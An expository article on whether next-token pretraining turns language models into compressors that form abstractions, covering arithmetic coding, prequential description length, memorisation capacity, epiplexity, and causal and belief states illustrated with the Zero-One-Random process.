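# Language-model pretraining as learned compression: does next-token prediction produce abstractions that keep what matters for prediction?

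## The argument and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next piece of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

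In information theory, a model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in few bits, so pretraining a language model trains a compressor. Hardly anyone disputes this, but researchers disagree about whether a network that gets good at prediction also forms abstractions, meaning internal summaries that keep only the differences between contexts that affect what comes next. If so, this helps explain why a system trained to guess words can also answer questions and write programs, and it gives researchers something definite to look for inside the network. Otherwise, low prediction error might come mostly from memorised fragments and shallow correlations.

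### Tokens, loss and the transformer

A token is the unit of text that the model handles, usually a word or part of a word. Take the unfinished sentence "The last train never came, so Omar took the". Given these tokens, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 1/4 for "bus", a little less for "taxi", and next to nothing for "of". During pretraining the corpus itself supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything. If the next token in the corpus is "bus", the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "bus". With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. The average of this penalty over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity:

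loss = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training nudges the network's numbers, over and over, in whatever direction lowers this average.

The network is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. At the final "the" of the example, it can bring in the information that the missing vehicle was a train. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the residual stream at the current position.

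Training sets a transformer's weights, which then stay the same for every text the model processes. The model computes its activations, which include the residual stream, anew for each text.

### Four links from prediction to abstraction

The argument that pretraining produces abstraction has four links:

1. Lowering the next-token loss is compression.
2. The best possible predictor needs only a summary of the past, one that merges contexts with the same future.
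3. Trained networks come to hold such a summary in their activations.
4. The model relies on the features found in that summary when it makes its predictions.

These claims need different kinds of support. It can be proved mathematically that lower loss means a shorter code, and that the best possible predictor needs only the information about the past that helps predict what comes next. But such a predictor may keep more than it needs, since one that stored the whole past word for word would predict equally well. What a real network stores depends on its architecture, its data and the course of training, so it has to be determined by experiment. Even a summary that researchers can read out of a network may be a by-product that the model never uses. To rule that out, they have to change the activations that encode the summary and check that the predictions change to match.

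In the example sentence, replacing "last" with "final" hardly changes the odds of "bus", but replacing "train" with "bus" greatly lowers them, because the bus is now the vehicle that never came. A summary that abstracts therefore merges the contexts that differ only in "last" and "final", but keeps those that differ in "train" and "bus" separate.

Omar's name is a harder case. Whether the traveller is Omar or Imran makes almost no difference to the very next word, but the text may mention the traveller again two sentences later, and a model that has lost the name will predict badly there. Whether a summary can drop the name therefore depends on whether "the same future" means the same next token or the same entire continuation. The loss scores one token at a time, but it scores every token in the passage. It is unclear whether that forces the network to carry the name forward in its summary,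 because attention can always retrieve it from the earlier position.

### States that nobody designed

Programmers have long built systems that summarise the past. A program that sends messages over a network might keep a variable whose value is idle, sending or error. The programmer decides in advance which distinctions matter, names the states, and writes the rules for moving between them. The program is designed to discard the rest of its history. Anyone can find out what state it is in by reading the variable.

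Now suppose that a transformer learns to predict this program's log files without being given a variable for the program's state. The line that usually follows a successful transmission differs from the line that follows a failure, so a model that doesn't distinguish the two situations has higher loss. Training therefore favours activations that differ between them. This learned state has no labels, may be spread over thousands of numbers and mixed with other information, and may not match the programmer's three divisions. It can also be graded. If the log so far leaves open whether the program is still sending or has hit an error, the best prediction weighs both possibilities, which requires something like a probability for each (called a belief state) rather than a single value.

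### Three things called compression

The word "compression" appears at both ends of the argument, and its meaning often changes on the way.

Compression, in its strictest sense, means encoding a text in fewer bits so that every character can be recovered. A method called arithmetic coding can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as a language model's total penalty for its tokens. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this with Qwen3, a family of openly available language models, on one megabyte of news articles published about a year after the models' release, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard compression program gzip reduced the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, and the newer zstd reduced them to 2.47. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, compressed them to 0.80, and one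 with 14 billion compressed them to 0.60.

The recipient also needs the model to decompress the data. When Greene included the weights in the compressed size, at one byte per parameter, the smallest model's result rose from 0.80 to 4,801 bits per byte, about 600 times the size of the uncompressed data. Greene extrapolated that this model would overtake zstd only once the data set reached about 2.88 gigabytes.

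This overhead can be avoided, because exact encoding does not depend on a stored model of the corpus. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105.39 megabytes, including the decoder and a small pretrained starting model. The full network has 163 million parameters and keeps learning while it compresses the file. The decoder repeats the same learning steps in the same order, so the finished weights never have to be sent.

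A compressor can predict text without abstraction. gzip has no learned parameters. It looks for repeats of recent text within a window of 32 kibibytes and replaces them with short back-references. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, primed it with Shakespeare and had it continue a prompt by searching for the bytes that compressed best. The output contained recognisable speaker names and broken scraps of verse. So gzip is a predictor, though a poor one, and its only summary of the past is a verbatim copy of the last 32 kibibytes. Anyone arguing that compression leads to abstraction therefore has to explain what very good compressors do that gzip does not.

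People also say that a model compresses its training corpus into its weights. According to Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, tens of terabytes of text are reduced to a model on the order of gigabytes. The model can't hold everything, so this compression is lossy, like a JPEG image. It can retain general rules, as well as passages repeated so often in the corpus that the model recites them word for word.

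The remaining use of "compression" concerns the text the model is currently processing. At every token the network computes a new activation vector, which may not preserve every detail of the context. When two different contexts lead to nearly the same vector, the model has merged them. Only this kind of compression is abstraction in the sense meant here.

Compression in the activations does not follow from the other two kinds. A model with very compact weights could still carry every word of the current prompt forward in its activations, and a huge model that had memorised half its corpus could still map thousands of different prompts to the same internal state. Conklin's essay moves between these claims within a few sentences. It first says that the corpus has to fit into the weights, then that words and concepts lie close together in the model's representations because they play similar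 roles in prediction. The second claim may well be true, but it is about activations, and the size of the weights cannot establish it.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the essay, does look at the representations. It reports that pretraining brings models close to the information bottleneck bound, which is the most information a summary can hold about its target for a given amount of information kept about its input. This is the right kind of evidence, whether or not the measurement is sound.

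### What advocates and critics claim

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Asked whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever surpass them, Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led ...". On this view, a model has to work out "what is it about the world that creates this set of statistics" in order to compress the statistics of text. Sutskever held that a good enough predictor could deduce from text the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to write as they do, and could then extrapolate to a person wiser than any who exists.

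The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* covers a talk in which Sutskever argued that a good compressor given two data sets together will find the structure they share, because it needs to encode that structure only once. This is a reason to expect compression to favor general patterns, but it does not establish how general they will be or what form they will take in a network.

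In a Stanford talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever also calls prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". If understanding is, for practical purposes, accurate prediction, then a model with low loss understands by definition, and we learn nothing about its internal states. This version of the claim is much safer than the one in the Patel interview, which could turn out false, but it is also much less informative.

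Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor) on a very large corpus of data". From afar, he wrote, modern AI may look like ordinary software, with many techniques each aimed at a particular capability. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, from which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki's description is more guarded than Sutskever's. He identifies compression as the source of the intelligence, but he calls the process "less interpretable" than designed software, and his description would remain true if the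 network's internal states turned out to be disorganized.

The opposing view is associated with an even better-known phrase, "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities about how these combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms. Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. If that is right, a text corpus leaves out half of the relation. Bender (2026) restates the point with a thought experiment about an octopus, an intelligent learner that has access only to form and so learns only patterns in form.

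According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, a forerunner of the parrot view, claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models have completed such sums for years. This counts against confident predictions about what training on form cannot do. It is weaker evidence about how the models work internally, since a model that had memorised a table of sums would also produce "eight".

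Much of the dispute is about the word "meaning", which the four links do not need. They require only that a network's activations track whatever in the earlier text helps predict the later text. One could accept Bender's definition in full, deny that any base model grasps meaning, and still accept all four links. Beyond definitions, the two sides contradict each other on whether the network contains internal structure corresponding to the process that produced the text. Sutskever's claim implies that it does, while Bender and colleagues' statement that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world" implies that it does not.

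In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) presented the two views as competing intuitions and found Sutskever's view "natural, but not formal". They replaced it with a question that has a definite answer. They asked what an optimal observer must keep track of to predict data generated by a known hidden process, and whether a trained transformer keeps track of the same thing.

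## How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns predictions into a file. The sender and the receiver hold the same model, and both start with the interval from 0 to 1. At each token, they cut the current interval into slices, one for every token in the vocabulary, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. The slice for the actual next token becomes the new interval. After the last token, the sender transmits a number in the final interval, using as few binary digits as possible.

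Suppose the text so far is "The last train never came, so Omar took" and the next words are "the bus home". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, and its slice runs from 0 to 0.5. It then gives "bus" 0.25, and the order of the vocabulary puts that slice in the third quarter of the current interval, from 0.25 to 0.375. It gives "home" 0.8, and that slice takes the first four fifths of the new interval, from 0.25 to 0.35. The final width is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1.

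Each extra binary digit halves the range that a number could lie in, so an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits to single out. Here that is 3.3 bits: 1 for "the", 2 for "bus" and 0.3 for the almost certain "home". In practice the sender needs four digits. The string 0100 stands for the range from 0.25 to 0.3125, which lies wholly inside the final interval. The receiver draws the same slices, finds the number in the slice for "the", then in the one for "bus", then in the one for "home", and so recovers the text exactly. (An end marker, or a length agreed in advance, tells the receiver when to stop.)

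The rounding up happens once per text, not once per token. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rounding adds at most about two bits and that the limited precision of real computers adds a negligible amount.

### From loss to entropy

The final width is the product of the token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

code length = Σ −log₂ q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

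q is the model's probability. The code length is the cross-entropy loss multiplied by the number of tokens, so any change to the weights that lowers the loss on a text shortens its code by the same proportion.

Now suppose that texts come from a source with true probabilities p. The average code length is the sum over all texts x of p(x) · (−log₂ q(x)). Adding and subtracting log₂ p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

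average code length = Σ p(x) · (−log₂ p(x)) + Σ p(x) · log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The first sum is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and model, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. If the source produces "bus" or "taxi" with equal probability and the model assigns them 1/4 and 3/4, the average code length is about 1.21 bits, of which 1 bit is the source's entropy and 0.21 bits come from the model's error.

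Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy. By 1950 Shannon had applied the idea to language, observing that more accurate models of English compress text into fewer bits, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) recount in *How much do language models memorize?*

A measured loss is the sum of the entropy and the divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence, and nobody knows the entropy of real text. In Greene's tests, the larger Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits per byte for news articles and 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Without knowing the entropy of each text, we can't tell whether Joyce's invented language is harder for any reader to predict or Qwen3 is a poor model of it.

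### Language models against gzip, PNG and FLAC

In the best-known demonstration that language models compress well, from September 2023, Delétang and colleagues used several models' predictions to compress data with arithmetic coding. The data were one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, split into chunks of 2,048 bytes. The largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and audio.

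| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, weights included | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, but both sets of figures are better than PNG's on images and FLAC's on speech. The Wikipedia result is the least informative of the three, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and the model may have memorised some of the test text.

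Chinchilla had seen few images and little speech in training, so its weights can hardly have contained those files. Its compression improved over the course of each chunk even though its weights stayed fixed, so it was adapting to the statistics of the bytes it had just read. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, could not do this and more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla may have picked up something simple, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a predictor that expects the next byte to resemble the last few already compresses images a good deal.

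*Language Modeling Is Compression* held its models fixed, whereas *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) adapted its model to the text. The team sorted a large set of chatbot conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, for each of ten topics. Without an adapter, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model compressed the conversations to 0.18 of their original size, calculated by giving every token the same number of bits. The ratio fell to 0.09 with the adapter for the right topic and to 0.13 with one for a wrong topic. The texts were the same in each case, so the entire reduction came from a smaller divergence.

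### Charging for the model

Chinchilla's weights occupy 140 gigabytes, so a file that includes them is 140 times the size of the data. Whether this should count against the model depends on how the model's size is counted. Under the minimum description length principle, models are ranked by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help. Adding a rule to the model reduces this total only if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 2 bits per use must therefore be used more than 500 times.

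The simplest way to apply the principle is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the model's weights and then the data. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that this works badly for neural networks. One of their examples is sending the 50,000 labels of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to a receiver who already has the photographs. Sending the labels without a model takes 166 kilobits. Sending a good classifier's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 428 megabits, over 2,500 times as much, so by this measure the classifier does not compress the labels.

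In a prequential code, such as the one tufazip uses, the sender and receiver train the same network in step, so the weights are never sent. Each batch of data takes as many bits as the network needs to encode it at that stage of training, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained weights. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code encoded the CIFAR10 labels in 45.3 kilobits, about a quarter of the bits needed without a model, using a network that classified 93% of new photographs correctly.

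The method suits language models because pretraining often goes through most of its data only once. In a single pass, the loss that the training program computes on each batch before updating the weights is the length of that batch's code. Adding up these losses gives the code length for the whole corpus, and the weights don't have to be sent separately. A network that learns faster produces a shorter code, however many parameters it has.

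To separate the bits that describe the model from those that describe the data, Blier and Ollivier subtracted the data's code length under the final network from the prequential code length. They interpreted the remainder as the information that the weights hold about the data. On a graph of loss during training, it is the area between the curve and its final level. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a prequential code encodes only data, not weights, so this interpretation needs a proof. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. On two image data sets, the remainder also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. Their theorem does not cover ordinary pretraining, because a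 language model's loss on its corpus stays well above zero.

### What fits in the weights

The pretraining loss does not penalize model size. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, and training then lowers the loss in any way the weights allow, including memorization. If anything forces the network to learn regularities, it is the network's limited capacity.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can memorise. They trained small GPT-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Because the strings contain no pattern to learn, a trained model can encode them in fewer bits only by memorising them. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the numerical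 precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2, based on made-up facts. These differences hardly matter here. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if it could use all 32 gigabytes of its weights for storage, it would have about one bit for every 60 tokens.

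A model like this cannot store most of its corpus word for word, yet it predicts ordinary text far better than gzip does, so it must be using regularities that hold across many passages. Greene's result on news articles written after training ended supports this more directly, because the model cannot have memorised them.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web pages. As the data set grew, the models memorised more of individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Memorisation then declined, and predictions on unseen text began to improve. One theory they offer is that a model which can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. With large enough data sets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Real corpora contain more repetition. A licence notice that appears ten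 thousand times is worth storing whole, and an average of one bit per 520 tokens leaves plenty of room for it.

Limited capacity also favours frequent patterns, whether or not they are deep. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how short the code for a corpus can become as the model is allowed to grow. In their account, the smallest models capture syntax, which saves bits in every sentence. Larger models add common facts, then rarer ones, and a model with capacity to spare starts to memorise noise. Their experiments with synthetic facts of varying frequency agreed with this order. Each model failed to learn facts that appeared less often than some threshold, and made up answers instead. Limited capacity therefore explains why models learn regularities, but those regularities can include a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, if the corpus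 repeats it often enough.

### Why a short code does not show abstraction

A lossless code has to reproduce everything, including details that don't help prediction. If each line of the network program's log ended with a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, every key would take 128 bits under any model. The word that reports success or failure would take perhaps one bit, or less if the model tracks the program's state. The keys would therefore take up nearly the whole compressed file, though they are useless for predicting the rest of the log. A model that tracks the program's state and one that does not would produce files that differ in length by less than one per cent, too little to tell the models apart by length alone.

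The other half of *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* concerns lossy compression, which here discards nearly everything. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and the larger Claude Opus answers them. Only the ten answers need to be sent, because the receiver can run Haiku to reproduce the questions. With those answers, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not, depending on the benchmark.

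Much of this came from the extra thinking. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the failed problems in a set of school mathematics, against 23% with Opus's help, and on competition mathematics it did better alone. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering. The contrast with lossless coding is still useful. Ten bits can be enough here because Rinberg and colleagues decided beforehand that only the final answer mattered, not the wording. The pretraining loss instead weights every token equally, whether it is a digit of a random key or the most important word in an argument.

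### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to divide the bits of a data set into those that describe something learnable and those that are noise. They begin with the two-part code and add a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples like it, within T steps, they pick the program P* that minimises

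|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average code length of the data X under it. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, a word they coined for its structural information. The remaining code length is its time-bounded entropy. In the log file, the format of the lines and the rules of the program would go into the epiplexity and the random keys into the entropy.

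The time limit matters because some data only looks random. A cryptographic generator can stretch a short seed into a long string of digits. To an observer with unlimited time, the string contains no more information than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to a feasible amount of computation (formally, polynomial time), the string has almost the highest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. This matches how little a language model could learn from the string.

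Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The faster estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, as in Blier and Ollivier's subtraction, and they acknowledge that it is a heuristic. In a stricter method, which takes two to ten times as long, they train one network on samples from another and count the bits needed to convey those samples. This gives an actual code for the trained network. The faster estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

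Their clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models soon learned to predict perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never fell, so entropy was high and there was no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. Neither the length of the generating program, which is about the same for all three rules, nor the final loss would have shown that rule 54 had the most to learn.

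Another experiment bears on Sutskever's claim that prediction requires working out what lies behind a text. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols and showed the model only part of the table. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. The program that generated the data never had to estimate anything, so a good predictor may need to perform computations that the source of its data does not, much as a reader has to deduce who the murderer is when the author just chose one.

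Among natural datasets, English web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, with over 99% of their information counted as random. A chess experiment tested whether data with more epiplexity teaches a model more. One model learned from games written as moves followed by the final position, and another from the same games with the position first. The second ordering had higher epiplexity but also a higher loss, because it was harder to predict. After further training, the second model was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage and about equal at solving chess puzzles.

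Unlike code length, epiplexity therefore separates learnable structure from noise, at least for a given computation budget. But it measures, in the paper's words, "the amount of structural information, irrespective of its content". If a corpus keeps repeating entries from a telephone directory with a million randomly assigned numbers, the best program for it has to contain the directory. The epiplexity is then large, but all of it is rote learning. More computation can also reduce the structure that the program has to contain. On rule 54, a model with enough computation to work through the intermediate steps suddenly needed a much shorter program than models that had to predict the result in one go. The researchers think it had switched from learned shortcuts to simulating the rule itself.

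Epiplexity is also the length of a program, which for a language model means the information in its weights. Like any measure of the weights, it does not determine which contexts the model merges in its activations.

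## What an ideal predictor must remember

Whether a predictor can safely merge two contexts depends only on what may follow them. Take two pasts, h and h′, and compare the probability of each possible continuation after h with its probability after h′. If these agree for every continuation of every length, the pasts are equivalent for prediction:

h ~ h′ when P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

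A causal state is the set of all pasts that are equivalent to one another in this way. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved its main properties in *Computational Mechanics*. "Causal" here means only that one state leads to the next with fixed probabilities.

Tosses of a fair coin have a single causal state, since past tosses give no information about the next one. The endless sequence 00110011… has four, one for each position in the cycle. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its current causal state, which is the average number of bits needed to record that state. It is 0 bits for the coin and 2 bits for the cycle. The coin has the greater code length, however, because each toss takes 1 bit to encode, while the tokens of the cycle take none once the observer knows the position. The random keys in the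 log file likewise add to its code length but not to its causal states.

### Why no smaller summary will do

A summary is a predictive sufficient statistic for the future if it predicts the future as well as the full past does. Causal states meet this condition by construction, because all the pasts in a state give the same probabilities for the future. Knowing which of those pasts occurred would not improve the forecast. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that sufficient states support the best possible strategy under any reasonable loss function, not only logarithmic loss.

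The full past is sufficient too, so the harder part is to show that causal states are minimal. They are minimal because any summary that merges pasts from two different causal states predicts worse than the full past. Suppose one past makes the next token certain to be 0, another makes it certain to be 1, and both are equally common. A summary that merges them must give the same forecast after both. Its best forecast is even odds, which has an average loss of 1 bit, compared with 0 for the full past. Merging pasts with any two different next-token distributions also increases the loss, because the entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts.

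A rival that loses nothing can therefore never mix causal states; it can only divide them more finely. Anyone who knows the rival's state can work out the causal state from it, so the rival takes at least as many bits to store. If it takes exactly as many, it is the same partition under different labels. (The proof allows for exceptions among pasts that have probability zero.)

An observer can also update a causal state without looking back, because the current state and the next token determine the next state. If two pasts share a state, every continuation has the same probability after either one. This includes the continuations that begin with 0, so the two pasts still share a state after a 0 arrives.

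Automata theory has an older result of the same form, the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, about machines that accept or reject strings. Two beginnings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always produces two accepted strings or two rejected ones. The equivalence classes are the states of the smallest deterministic machine that accepts exactly the right strings, and a finite machine exists exactly when there are finitely many classes. Causal states are defined by the same test, with the probabilities of endings in place of acceptance.

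### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Causal states are defined using only pasts and futures. In a controlled experiment, the researcher also knows the mechanism that produces the tokens, often a hidden Markov model. At each step, this model emits a token and moves to its next hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

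An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens usually can't tell which hidden state the model is in. What the observer can keep is a belief state: a row b of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When token x arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by that token's matrix and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1 again:

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries of b T⁽ˣ⁾. This total is the probability the observer gave to x before it arrived, so its negative logarithm is the token's code length.

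The belief is sufficient because it fixes the probability of every continuation, but it need not be minimal. If a model has two hidden states that behave identically, beliefs that differ only in how they divide probability between those states give every continuation the same probability, so they correspond to the same causal state. Beliefs also depend on the choice of model, and many different hidden Markov models can generate the same process, whereas the causal states depend only on the process.

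### The Zero-One-Random process

Shai and colleagues use a small example that they call the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states. The zero state emits 0 and moves to the one state. The one state emits 1 and moves to the random state, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to the zero state. With the states in the order zero, one, random, and semicolons between rows, the matrices are:

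T⁽⁰⁾ = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0]

T⁽¹⁾ = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; ½ 0 0]

An observer who joins at an unknown moment starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 1, multiplying by T⁽¹⁾ gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the total of 1/2 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, multiplying by T⁽⁰⁾ gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). The rest of the table follows from the same arithmetic.

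| Tokens seen | Zero state | One state | Random state | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 010 or 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "10" and after "01", but for different reasons. After "01", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, because no other reading fits. After "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, in which case a 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed, in which case a 1 comes next.

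If the third token is 0, "10" becomes "100", which is always followed by 1, and "01" becomes "010", which is always followed by 0. A predictor that treated "10" and "01" as the same would predict the third token as well as an observer with the right belief. On the fourth, however, it could only give 0 and 1 equal probability, for a loss of one bit, while the observer would have no loss. The table has seven different beliefs but only five different next-token predictions.

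In this process, the ambiguity lasts for at most three tokens. After that, the observer knows the hidden state, and the three hidden states have different next-token odds. The four uncertain beliefs are transient causal states, which occur only before the observer has identified the hidden state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such states as the computational effort of synchronising with the process. In some other processes, the ambiguity never ends. Suppose a source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. The odds are even before each of the first two bits, but before the second, the observer must already remember the first in order to predict the third.

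Predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2001, describe the present by the probabilities of a few chosen future events instead of by hidden states. For the Zero-One-Random process, two events are enough. The first is that the next token is 0, and the second is that the next two tokens are both 0. Their probabilities are 1/2 and 0 after "10", and both are 1/2 after "01". At most n of these probabilities are needed to describe a hidden Markov model with n states.

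The theory applies to more than text from a small hidden Markov model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a generalised version in which the entries of the state vector need not be probabilities. This version has the same update rule and can represent any distribution over sequences, though the vector is not guaranteed to be short.

### The next token or the whole future

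"Sufficient for prediction" therefore has two meanings, and papers on language models differ in which they use. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines a predictive sufficient statistic by the next token alone, and notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger condition. Shalizi and Crutchfield require sufficiency for the whole future, but acknowledge that a summary for a shorter horizon could be simpler than the causal states and predict that horizon just as well.

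If a machine computes each new summary from only the old summary and the new token, then getting every next-token probability right requires it to keep what it needs to predict the rest of the future. The probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities. For any given continuation, the current summary determines every later summary, and therefore every probability in that product.

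*Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) shows how much extra memory a machine can need to keep its state up to date. The number of ones among the last n bits takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. But a machine that stores only this number can't update it, because it must subtract the bit that drops out of the window and it no longer has that bit. If the machine gives two histories the same state, it can't tell them apart after any shared continuation, even if the answer to a later question depends on the difference.

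A recurrent network is a machine of this kind, but a transformer is not, because its attention can access earlier tokens. So the proof does not show that a transformer must hold the whole-future summary at any one position.

### Why prediction can take more memory than generation

A program needs three states to produce Zero-One-Random text, but an observer needs seven to predict it from an unknown starting point. The observer needs more because it has to infer the program's current state from the tokens, and it needs a separate belief for each degree of uncertainty about that state.

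Usually the gap is far wider. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) credits David Blackwell with discovering in the 1950s that finite hidden Markov models generically lead to infinitely many beliefs. One of the paper's examples has just two hidden states, so a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. The beliefs an observer can reach form a Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle of a line segment, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on without end. An exact predictor for this two-state source therefore has infinitely many causal states.

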